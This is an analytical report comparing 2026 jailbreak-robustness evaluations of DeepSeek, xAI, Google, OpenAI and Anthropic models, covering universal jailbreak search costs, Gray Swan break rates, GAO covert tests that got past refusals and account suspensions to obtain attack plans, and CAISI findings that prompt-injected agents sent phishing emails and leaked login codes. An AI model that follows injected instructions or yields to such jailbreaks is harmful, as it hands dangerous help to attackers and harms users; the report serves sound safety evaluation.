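FAR.AI used a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, to grade the answers, and five members of its red team checked 600 of the grades. The automated grader agreed with them 89% of the time. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. The miss rate was nearly the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%), so grading errors probably don't explain the difference between Google and xAI. They don't explain the zeros either, because the team read 200 randomly chosen answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no harmful ones. The true share for those models was therefore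 at most about 1.5%.

The biology results are less clear. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, but the grader missed a third of the harmful biology answers in the checked sample. If it misses that many in general, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The threshold was reachable, since ten jailbreaks passed it against Grok 4.3, but the grader's errors may have hidden others.

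### What the dollar figures mean

Each headline figure is the amount FAR.AI spent on random search against a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Multiplying each figure by the number of jailbreaks gives a total of about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's cost per jailbreak is nearly five times Grok's, mostly because the search found 3.5 times as many jailbreaks for Grok, and partly because the queries to Gemini cost more. The figures therefore depend on API prices, and a company that doubled its prices without changing its safeguards would appear twice as expensive to break.

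An average is also a poor guide to what one attacker would pay. Many of the 63 jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 may be small variations on one idea, and an attacker who finds something promising still has to check that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, which is roughly

cost ≈ price per attempt × jailbreaks tried before one works × attempts per jailbreak

The imagined attacker tries the jailbreaks in random order, each on 8 requests. If a jailbreak works on at least half of them, the attacker tries it on about 100 requests, and stops at the first jailbreak that passes the 75% bar. When the successful jailbreaks resemble each other, the formula counts them as fewer jailbreaks, which raises the cost.

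| Field | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is over $14,200 in every field.

These figures cast doubt on two claims in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement. The announcement gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in cyber, its weakest field. That is the simple average. Under the second estimate, cyber is the most expensive of the four fields in which Grok broke, probably because many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-copies of each other or only just met the threshold. The announcement also says $58 is enough to get harmful information "across every domain we tested". This is wrong, at least by its own definition, because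 FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology by either method.

The $14,200 is a different kind of number because it depends on how many jailbreaks FAR.AI tried. If none of 1,000 random jailbreaks works, up to about 3 in 1,000 of all such jailbreaks could still work, by the same rule of thumb as for refusals (3/n). The $14,200 is a lower bound, the estimated cost of searching until one that rare turns up. It is the same for Claude Fable 5 in every field as for Grok 4.5 in biology. If FAR.AI had tried ten times as many jailbreaks and still found none, the bound would have been about ten times higher for the same models.

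FAR.AI's announcement puts the spread between the best and worst models at over a hundredfold, but that figure compares the simple average for Grok 4.5 with the second estimate's bound for the leading models. With the second estimate for both, the leading models cost at least 70 to 140 times as much to break as Grok 4.5, depending on the field. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting the team tried, but the dollar amounts changed. As the team varied how the attacker screens jailbreaks, Grok's typical cost ranged from $120 to $925 and Gemini's from $285 to $3,300.

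These costs cover API payments by an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They leave out the work of building the tools and the chance that a developer notices the traffic and closes the account. An attacker with the expert's skill, however, would spend much less on Grok or Gemini than these figures. The dollar amounts are best read as a ranking of the models with rough distances between them.

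### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. A model meets it if nobody can readily find a version of the jailbreaks in FAR.AI's collection that reliably gets practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed the standard in the July results, which means they were easy to jailbreak. Models that pass may still be vulnerable to attacks outside the collection.

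FAR.AI based its standard on defenses that developers have described publicly and that some already use. It recommends filters that can read disguised text, monitors that check the model's reasoning and internal activity, training the model to put the developer's instructions before the user's, and tests that combine several jailbreaking techniques. Anthropic added filters of this kind to a released model in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same that July.

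The launch announcement concludes that weak security "is a choice, not a limit of technology". The technical report gives some reason to doubt this, because Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. A trailing developer can copy the published design, but it still has to train the filters, test them with attacks and fix the weaknesses without blocking too many harmless requests. If that takes most of a year, xAI could have started in earnest in early 2026 and still have failed in July because it had chosen to start late.

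### The chance of a break per attempt

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* was newer and covered more models, with results for 54 in chemistry and in biology. Each result is the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with a chemical or biological weapon, in a single message or over a conversation. Gray Swan keeps the test items private and collects attacks through public contests that have paid out more than $1 million. People devised some of those attacks against live models, whereas FAR.AI built fixed combinations of mostly public techniques.

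The newest entries include two models from OpenAI and one from Google.

| Model | Report date | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 17 November 2026 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 17 November 2026 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 18 November 2026 | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The gap between Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra is 4.3 points in chemistry and 3.3 in biology. In chemistry, an attacker would need about 18 attempts on average to break Gemini and about 71 to break Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would succeed at least once 95% of the time against Gemini and 51% against Astra. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figures are probably lower for both.

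A model can have a low average break rate and still be vulnerable to reusable jailbreaks, so these numbers don't show that Google caught up after July. If 5% of the attacks in a collection work on every request and the other 95% never work, the chance of a break per attempt is 5%, yet anyone who finds one of the successful attacks can use it on every request. In FAR.AI's random search, only 6% of the jailbreaks were universal against Grok 4.5, the weakest model in the test. To tell whether Google has closed the gap, somebody would have to run FAR.AI's jailbreaks on Gemini 4 Neon or Gray Swan's on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

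Gray Swan's contest of 16 to 27 November 2026 tested a wider field of models. Participants sent 5.7 million messages to the models without knowing their names, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, at 0.3% per attempt, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4%. The gap was 11 percentage points, or a ratio of 38.

Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke anything. Those who did averaged more than 130 breaks each, so the rate per attempt combines many people who never succeeded with a minority who succeeded repeatedly. A determined attacker with some talent should expect to succeed on more than 0.3% of attempts, even against the strongest model.

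Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. The firm advertises in *Research-First AI Security* that the world's leading AI labs trust it, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. OpenAI's models do well on the tracker, but OpenAI's model also held up in FAR.AI's test, which used different attacks and a different grader, so favoritism is not needed to explain the result.

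### Open-weight models and harmless requests

Neither FAR.AI's ranking nor the three Gray Swan results above include a model that people can download. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched a Safety Index on 1 December 2026 that includes both downloadable models and closed ones. The index covers 56 models and combines five tests (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). Four are existing public tests, and the company wrote the fifth to check whether refusals hold up under common jailbreaking techniques. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and child abuse. It leaves out areas like bias, where the right answer is a matter of judgment.

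Each model's score combines the share of harmful requests it refuses with the share of harmless requests on the same subjects that it answers. Artificial Analysis gives refusals more weight. If refusals counted double, for example, a model that refused 95% of harmful requests but answered only 60% of harmless ones would score (2 × 95 + 60) / 3 = 83. A model that refused 80% and answered 90% would also score 83, although it would let through four times as many harmful requests.

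Because the index combines harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests, two developers can have the same score without being equally hard to misuse, and a trailing developer can raise its score just by refusing fewer harmless requests. Comparing developers therefore requires both rates as well as the total. FORTRESS, one of the five tests, was originally designed to measure the two separately. On its own leaderboard for the test, Scale Labs gives each model one score for harmful answers and another for over-refusal, and the best models score low on both.

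The other important decision is how to access the models. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, and runs open-weight models on its own machines without any filters. It does this to simulate a motivated attacker, who would download the weights and skip the filters. But this means that part of the gap comes from how companies distribute their models. Suppose two developers train their models equally well, and each model refuses 70% of harmful requests on its own. One developer serves its model behind a filter that catches 80% of the rest, raising its refusal rate to 94%. If the other publishes its weights, the index would show a gap of 24 points even though the training was the same.

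That comparison is fair for someone worried about the most dangerous use of each model, but not for judging how carefully a company trains its models or what a user of its app would encounter. This way of testing also affects what the index can show over time. The optional risk filter that DeepSeek added to its API in November 2026 could not have changed the model's score, because Artificial Analysis does not test the model through that API.

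The method is still lenient toward open-weight models because it leaves out retraining. A high score for one of these models therefore shows only that it resists people who download it and don't retrain it.

FAR.AI's separate test of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, described in *Security Stress Test* (2026), found that attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field. FAR.AI later used a jailbroken copy of V4-Pro to draft the harmful requests for its own leaderboard. It then had three other open-weight models rate the more technical requests because closed models often refused.

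### Strong safeguards also fail

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most used AI products. All four produced feasible information for an attack. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (October 2026) gives the details but replaces the products' names with letters.

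GAO worked with experts to choose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid, and randomly assigned each product to one of them. Every product's safeguards responded at first by refusing, removing information or suspending the account. The investigators then got around the safeguards with common techniques, and every product generated its plan in less than 12 hours. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were viable. Company officials generally told GAO that they would keep improving their products' safety.

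This seems to contradict FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's or OpenAI's models in any field, including explosives, but the tests differed. FAR.AI counted only jailbreaks that worked on at least 75% of a field's requests, whereas GAO needed only one plan from each product. GAO's investigators also worked with each product for hours, while FAR.AI used jailbreaks set in advance. GAO ran its tests in the spring, on products that may have been running older models.

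The subject matter probably also helped GAO. Timm and colleagues note that developers have put the most effort into safeguards against biological weapons and cyberattacks. One of the plans GAO obtained was for a firearms attack on a substation, which falls outside both areas, and much of what such an attack requires is ordinary information about places and equipment. Strong results in biology and cyber are weak evidence of how a model handles a conventional attack.

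GAO's results do not show that the four products are equally safe. The investigators tried one scenario on each, and the report would list a product that failed after 20 minutes alongside one that failed after 11 hours. With a dozen hours per product, as with 500 attempts per request, testers can break almost everything, so the results don't show the gap.

Leading developers' safeguards have also failed within a working day in their strongest areas. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards with six hours of expert work. OpenAI says it fixed the problem and that its own outside testers confirmed the repair, but UK AISI was unable to verify the final version. FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. That may mean the repair worked, or it may only reflect the kind of attack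 FAR.AI used. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the model's responses because of their cost, and acknowledge that these can be especially effective against the most robust models. Their counts of zero for the leading developers are therefore weaker evidence than their high counts for Grok and Gemini.

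## DeepSeek from R1 to V4

DeepSeek's models were about as easy to jailbreak in May 2026 as in January 2025. Testers got R1 to answer 100% of harmful requests in its first month, R1-0528 to answer 94% in a comparison published in September 2025, and V4-Pro to answer 98% to 100% in the spring of 2026. Different teams ran these tests with different requests and attacks, so a difference of a few points means little. V4-Pro reliably refuses dangerous requests made without a jailbreak, but R1 already refused most of the worst ones.

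### The first tests of R1

Eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a test of its safeguards. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench and ran an automated jailbreaking program on each. The program found a working jailbreak for all 50, and the assessment cost less than $50. OpenAI's o1-preview, also a reasoning model, gave harmful answers to 26% of the jailbreak requests (Dyos, 2025, *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts*).

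That is a gap of 74 points, but it depends heavily on the choice of rival. Commenters on Cisco's post pointed out that its chart showed GPT-4o and a Llama model doing little better than R1. One commenter put GPT-4o's rate at 86%, which would make the gap 14 points. Cisco also counted a request as broken if the program found any jailbreak for it, so the result reflects repeated attempts rather than a single try. With only 50 requests, R1's true rate could have been as low as 94%.

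Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", but the test did not examine how R1's training affected its refusals. Several readers offered a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek had put little effort into safeguards for a model it was giving away. A later project by Huawei and Zhejiang University lends some support to their view. It produced a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). If so, R1's training did not prevent others from adding safeguards later.

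Other teams also found R1 weaker than American models, though by different margins. The security firm Enkrypt AI reported that R1 was four times as likely as OpenAI's o1 to write malware and other insecure code, according to the Axios article *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025). Murphy and colleagues used a dozen fixed jailbreaks and rated R1 only somewhat less robust than its American rivals.

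### DeepSeek's own safety report

DeepSeek published its own safety tests of R1 in *Nature* on 17 September 2025, eight months after releasing the model. Some of the comparison scores date from April 2025, so people who adopted R1 at launch could not have consulted them. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) reports tests of R1 both alone and behind the filter that protects DeepSeek's official service. A keyword check flags risky conversations, and another DeepSeek model, V3, then checks those conversations against a list of standards covering local law as well as crime and violence. If an answer breaks a standard, the service withdraws it.

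For their main test, the team wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of risk and translated them into English, making 1,120 questions across both languages. They repeated the test with jailbreaks drawn at random from a collection of 2,232. GPT-4o judged whether each response was safe, unsafe or a refusal. The American models ran with any filters their companies apply.

| Model | Unsafe answers, plain requests | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks | Refusals, with jailbreaks |
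|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

DeepSeek's own figures support the outside criticism of the downloadable model. Under jailbreaks, R1 alone was 74 points behind o1, the same gap Cisco had found between R1 and o1-preview. The preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) rates R1 alone as moderately safe and comparable to GPT-4o. The table supports this for plain requests, where the two are 3 points apart, but under jailbreaks R1 gave unsafe answers nearly three times as often as GPT-4o.

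With the filter on, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers under jailbreaks than any of its American rivals. It mostly refused, which DeepSeek ranks below giving a safe answer that explains the risk. The questions all concern risky subjects, so the test doesn't show how many harmless requests the filter blocks. DeepSeek ran the test itself, using jailbreaks it had collected in advance, while Cisco's program searched for a jailbreak for each request. The 4.3% rate is therefore good evidence that the filter stops ready-made jailbreaks, but weak evidence about attackers who adapt to it.

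Guo and colleagues also ran HarmBench without jailbreaks. Without the filter, R1 gave safe responses to 35% of the requests, compared with 84% for o1. Adding the filter raised R1's score to 89%. They attribute much of R1's low score to requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics, which it did not refuse. R1 also displays its reasoning, and when the team judged only its final answers, its score without the filter rose to 58%. Some of the harmful material must have appeared in the reasoning, so hiding the reasoning from users would have removed part of the problem.

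The paper ends its safety tests by advising developers who build services on open-weight models to add a filter like DeepSeek's. Such a filter does not stop people who download the weights to misuse them.

### R1, R1-0528 and V3.1

The best comparison of successive DeepSeek releases comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 30 September 2025 it published results for R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, along with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

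CAISI also tested whether agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, could be hijacked by prompt injections, which are malicious instructions placed in the material an agent reads. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents based on leading American models. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login credentials.

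NIST's summary gives these figures only for R1-0528, which it calls DeepSeek's most secure model in both tests. Press accounts of the full report add one hijacking result each for R1 (Ticong) and V3.1 (Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*).

| Test | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | American models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to malicious requests under a common jailbreak | 94% or more | 94% | 94% or more | 8% |
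| Hijacked agent tries to leak two-factor login codes | 37% | not reported | not reported | 4% |
| Hijacked agent produces phishing emails | not reported | not reported | 48% | 0% (leading model) |

The "94% or more" entries follow from R1-0528 being the most secure of the three models. This also means that V3.1, released three months after R1-0528, was no safer in either test. On jailbreaks it was at most 6 points worse, because R1-0528 already answered 94% of requests. It may have been much worse on hijacking, but the 37% and 48% come from different attacks, so they don't show whether V3.1 was easier to hijack than R1. Ticong puts the answer rate under public jailbreaks at 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for American models. The DeepSeek figure is slightly above NIST's 94%, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.

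V3.1 was the most capable of the three models, so DeepSeek had raised its models' ability without raising their resistance to misuse.

R1-0528 may not even have been safer than R1. Promptfoo, which makes AI testing tools, tested both models in 39 categories. R1 passed 53.5% of tests on average (*DeepSeek R1 Security Report*), while R1-0528 passed only 40.4% (*DeepSeek R1 (May 28th Update) Security Report*). These averages combine misuse with matters such as a company's brand, but the newer model also did worse in the trust and safety group, where the pass rate fell from 56% to 39%. CAISI, however, ranked R1-0528 as safer than R1. Because the two evaluations disagree, the most cautious conclusion is that the May 2025 update made little difference to safety.

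### Objections to CAISI's comparison

CAISI did this work under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs it to evaluate advanced models from China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". An agency with that assignment has a motive to pick tests that DeepSeek would fail. DeepSeek had no such motive, but its own jailbreak test showed a gap of 56 to 74 points between R1 alone and the American models.

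The political framing matters more for the choice of comparison models. All four American models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers. Weslan Hansen, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, noted that CAISI had left out xAI's Grok. Grok 4 did worse than R1 in Stanford's HarmBench scores that November. CAISI had measured how far DeepSeek trailed two companies, but NIST announced the result as a difference between American and Chinese AI.

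A more technical objection is that the test treated the two sides differently. According to Ticong, CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights on its own machines. The weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4 are not public, so CAISI must have reached those models through an online service. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) describes the same arrangement in a test of another Chinese company's model. In that test, the American models ran with their developers' usual filters, and the Chinese models had no added filter. CAISI warned that tests through the Chinese companies' own APIs might give different results, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations".

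DeepSeek reports that its filter cut R1's unsafe answers under jailbreaks from 86% to 4%, so the filter could make a very large difference. CAISI's 94% is a fair estimate for someone who downloads the model, but it may be far too high for someone who uses DeepSeek's app. An outsider would have to attack DeepSeek's own service to find out how much the filter matters in practice.

### V3.2 and V4-Pro

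Few published safety tests cover V3.2, which was released in December 2025. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) used it to plan the actions of an embodied agent, one that acts in a physical setting, and attacked the agent with five kinds of jailbreak. On average, 41.9% of malicious instructions led to the harmful outcome, compared with 47.7% when GPT-4o was the planner. By this measure, V3.2 was slightly more robust than an OpenAI model about a year and a half older. But an instruction counts only if the agent manages to carry it out, so a clumsy planner would also look safe, and the figure cannot be compared with CAISI's 94%.

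CAISI evaluated DeepSeek again when the company released a preview of V4-Pro in April 2026, but this time it did not test safeguards. CAISI (2026) compared costs and used nine benchmarks in cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It placed V4-Pro roughly level with GPT-5 and about eight months behind the best American models, whereas DeepSeek had estimated a lag of three to six months. The evaluation shows how much DeepSeek's capabilities had improved, but not whether the earlier 94% figure had changed.

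DeepSeek did not supply the missing figures when it released the preview. The contents list of its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), includes sections on architecture, training and tests of ability, but none on safety.

That May, FAR.AI tested V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official API with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. V4-Pro blocked every request sent without a jailbreak. FAR.AI then tried three attacks, none of which requires expertise in machine learning.

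| Attack | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak made for V3.2 | about 15 minutes | 100% |
| New jailbreak | about 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| New jailbreak that needs more control over the API | about 150 minutes | 99.6% |

*Security Stress Test* reports that the public jailbreak, which had circulated on social media, worked on V4-Pro without any changes. Developers usually patch exact attacks once they circulate widely, which is why Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks for FAR.AI's leaderboard instead of copying them. DeepSeek either did not try to block this one in V4-Pro or failed. Blocking one known jailbreak would not make a model robust, but it is among the easiest improvements a developer can make between releases. That this one still worked suggests that DeepSeek was not working through public attacks on its models.

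FAR.AI's test answers the political objection to CAISI fairly well, since FAR.AI's leaderboard was just as critical of xAI and Google.

FAR.AI's test only partly answers the objection about missing filters. The team used DeepSeek's own API rather than downloaded weights, so the results include any protection that DeepSeek applied to the API by default. There may have been none, since DeepSeek's change log dates the API's optional risk filter to November 2026, six months after the test, which suggests that the API had no comparable filter in May. The team did not test DeepSeek's app, which does have safety checks. The results therefore show that businesses building on the API got a model that was easy to jailbreak, but not whether the filter in the *Nature* paper would have stopped the same attacks.

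FAR.AI did not run these attacks on other companies' models either, so the test shows how vulnerable V4-Pro is but not how it compares with them. The nearest evidence on the gap is CAISI's July 2026 assessment, which included V4 as a comparison. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions at a much higher rate than the American models, and V4 and the other Chinese models answered at a higher rate still. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than V4. So the gap between DeepSeek and the leading American developers was still large in the summer of 2026, at least for the downloaded model.

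The July results cannot show whether that gap had narrowed since September 2025, because CAISI had changed its method. For the new cyber test, it tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and counted the most effective one, whereas the earlier summary describes one common technique.

DeepSeek has released several models since the V4-Pro preview, including the final version of V4-Pro in August 2026 and V4.1-Flash in September. As of early December, NIST listed no CAISI evaluation of any of them. FAR.AI's results apply to the preview, and DeepSeek may have changed V4-Pro's safeguards before releasing the final version.

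### What improved

The table sets DeepSeek's results on plain requests beside its results under attack.

| Model | Tester | What the tester attacked | Unsafe answers, plain requests | Unsafe answers, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Cisco | not stated | not reported | 100% |
| R1 | Guo and colleagues | model alone | 25% | 86% |
| R1 | Guo and colleagues | model with filter | 9% | 4% |
| R1-0528 | CAISI | downloaded weights | not reported | 94% |
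| V4-Pro (preview) | FAR.AI | DeepSeek's API | 0% | 98–100% |

On plain requests, unsafe answers fell from 25% for R1 alone to none for V4-Pro. Much of that fall probably comes from differences between the two sets of questions. FAR.AI asked about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, which models tend to refuse most readily, while DeepSeek's set also covered subjects such as discrimination and family ethics. R1 had already scored 0.98 on SimpleSafetyTests, whose blatant requests are closer to FAR.AI's, so DeepSeek had only a few points left to gain on the most dangerous plain requests.

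Resistance to jailbreaks did not measurably improve in any test of a DeepSeek model without its filter. Because success rates were so close to 100%, the tests could have missed some progress, but FAR.AI needed only 15 minutes and an old jailbreak to succeed, so any such progress was probably small.

Meanwhile the models became more useful to an attacker. FAR.AI found that a jailbroken V4-Pro kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. CAISI rated V4-Pro level with GPT-5. In September 2025, GPT-5 and other American models had together answered 8% of malicious requests. The attacks in the two tests differed, but by the spring of 2026 anyone could download a model about as capable as GPT-5 and jailbreak it almost every time. DeepSeek was about eight months behind in ability and further behind in safeguards.

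## xAI from Grok 4 to Grok 4.6

Since August 2025, xAI has reported that its Grok models refuse nearly every harmful request, even under jailbreaks. But outside testers found them easy to jailbreak as late as July 2026, when FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5. The exception is biology, where both xAI's and outside testers' results improved during 2026.

### The missing model card

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card. Nolan pointed out that in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the company had signed commitments to be open about its models' abilities and risks. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Google and OpenAI had also released models before their cards, which Marks acknowledged, according to Futurism's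 *Ring The Alarm*. His complaint was that those companies had at least tested their models and written up what they found.

The public therefore had to rely on users and security firms. An anonymous researcher on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, concluded from their tests that Grok 4 had "no meaningful safety guardrails". Five days after the launch, SplxAI's *Grok 4 Without Guardrails* (2025) reported that the model failed most of the firm's safety benchmarks. SplxAI then used its tool to write a protective instruction for the model, and the score rose to 98%. The firm sells that tool, so it had a reason to make the first result look bad.

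xAI published the card on 20 August, six weeks after the model. It was the company's first, according to ailabwatch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company admitted that earlier Groks had been willing to help with serious crimes. It reported that Grok 4 answered 0% of harmful requests, and at most 1% with jailbreaks.

These figures are compatible with the July testers' findings, because xAI tested the versions on sale in August. xAI credited much of the result to a standing instruction containing its refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks. That fits SplxAI's finding that Grok 4 behaved far better with such an instruction. xAI doesn't state when it added the policy, but it rewrote other parts of Grok 4's instructions within days of the launch, after the model looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Grok 4 may therefore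 have been as weak in July as the testers found and much stronger in August without any retraining.

### Whether refusals are theater

The July tests started an argument among people concerned with AI safety. Some held that refusing questions about weapons is mostly for show. They most feared a highly capable system escaping human control, and they argued that this danger depends on a system's capabilities, not on whether it refuses ugly requests. Anyone can get a base model to write hideous things, they said, and training it not to has no bearing on whether a later version could seize power. They accused the critics of confusing humanity's survival with protecting a brand. One participant thought a model trained never to refuse might even be slightly more useful for supervising other AI systems.

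Critics replied that xAI took less care than its rivals because Grok 4 did not refuse questions about nerve agents. xAI's defenders answered that skipping a useless precaution is not negligence. Another objection was that even an imperfect safeguard would slow down people in crisis, who could easily get instructions for self-harm from Grok 4.

The August card strengthened the critics' argument because xAI reported that Grok 4 had enough knowledge to be dangerous. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Grok 4 scored 60% through the API and 71% in the web version, compared with 22% for human experts. xAI concluded that the risk of malicious use was low "with these mitigations", meaning the refusal policy, the standing instruction and filters for biological and chemical weapons. Its case for releasing the model therefore depended on these safeguards. If they were weak, xAI had failed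 at a basic safety task that it had told the public it had done. One critic said it would have been more reassuring if xAI had openly called misuse safeguards theater, but that was not its position.

ailabwatch took a middle view. The post called xAI's plan against misuse disappointing but much less important than its plans for catastrophic risks in general, because the misuse plan addresses only a fraction of misuse risks.

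Much of this dispute is about which danger matters most. The skeptics were right that refusal rates are poor evidence about loss of control. Their argument would work for misuse if Grok 4 could provide little more information than a search engine, but xAI's own test scores make that hard to believe. The two sides also disagreed about whether a company that neglects an easy precaution will neglect harder ones. That is plausible, but one model's refusals aren't enough evidence to show it.

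### What xAI reported

The next table gives the main figures from six model cards, including those for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), and the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), both published under xAI's later name, SpaceXAI. The first two columns of results are answer rates, so lower is better. AgentHarm is a public test of whether a model will carry out openly malicious tasks, such as fraud, as an agent using tools. Ranges cover different versions of a model and different placements of the jailbreak.

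| Model | Card date | Answered, plain requests | Answered, with jailbreaks | AgentHarm | Refused, biology / chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 0% | 0–1% | 14% | not reported |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 0% | 0–1% | 8–10% | not reported |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 5–7% | 0–2% | 4–14% | 97% / 100% (filter only) |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 0% | 0–2% | 30% | not reported |
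| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | 1.1% | 0.73% | not reported | 97.9% / 96.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 0.93% | 0.04% | not reported | 100% / 100% |

The cards for Grok 4 Fast, Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.6 are dated the day each model was released. The Grok 4.5 card is dated six days after the model's release, and the Grok 4.20 card is dated four weeks after the model reached the API.

Grok 4.1's 5–7% on plain requests can't be compared with the apparently better 0% for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, because the earlier cards covered only the English requests in a test that was supposed to include six languages. xAI found and corrected the mistake while testing Grok 4.1. The fall to 0% for Grok 4.20 is a fairer comparison, since xAI describes the same multilingual test in the cards for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20.

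The filter that xAI tested for Grok 4.1 missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biological knowledge and none of those about chemistry. When the requests came with prompt injections, it missed 20% of those about biology and 12% of those about chemistry. xAI called this filter "new and more robust". xAI gave no filter figures for Grok 4.20.

### Why jailbreaks can seem to make a model safer

Grok 4.1's reasoning version answered 7% of plain requests but only 2% of requests with jailbreaks. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 show the same pattern, which is odd because jailbreaks are supposed to get more answers.

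One reason is how xAI counts. According to xAI, the jailbreak test for Grok 4.1 measures whether jailbreaks get the model to answer requests that it "previously would have refused". If the rate covers only those requests, the 7% that the model already answers are left out. The total share an attacker could get answered, with or without a jailbreak, would then be

0.07 + (0.93 × 0.02) ≈ 0.09

or about 9%, higher than either published figure. xAI doesn't give the exact denominator, and in the Grok 4 card it describes adding jailbreaks to the full set of requests, so the method may have changed between cards.

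A jailbreak can also make a harmful request easier to recognize. In the cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, the intent behind the plain requests ranges from clear to well hidden. A model may miss a hidden purpose but recognize the wording of a public jailbreak, especially since xAI has trained or instructed its models to resist jailbreaks. Finally, some jailbreaks make the answer vague or garbled, and a grader may count such an answer as safe because it is no help to anyone.

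Attackers can leave out the jailbreak when it doesn't help. A jailbreak rate below the plain rate therefore mainly indicates that the tested jailbreaks were weak, and gives little evidence of how the model would fare against better ones.

### Results that got worse

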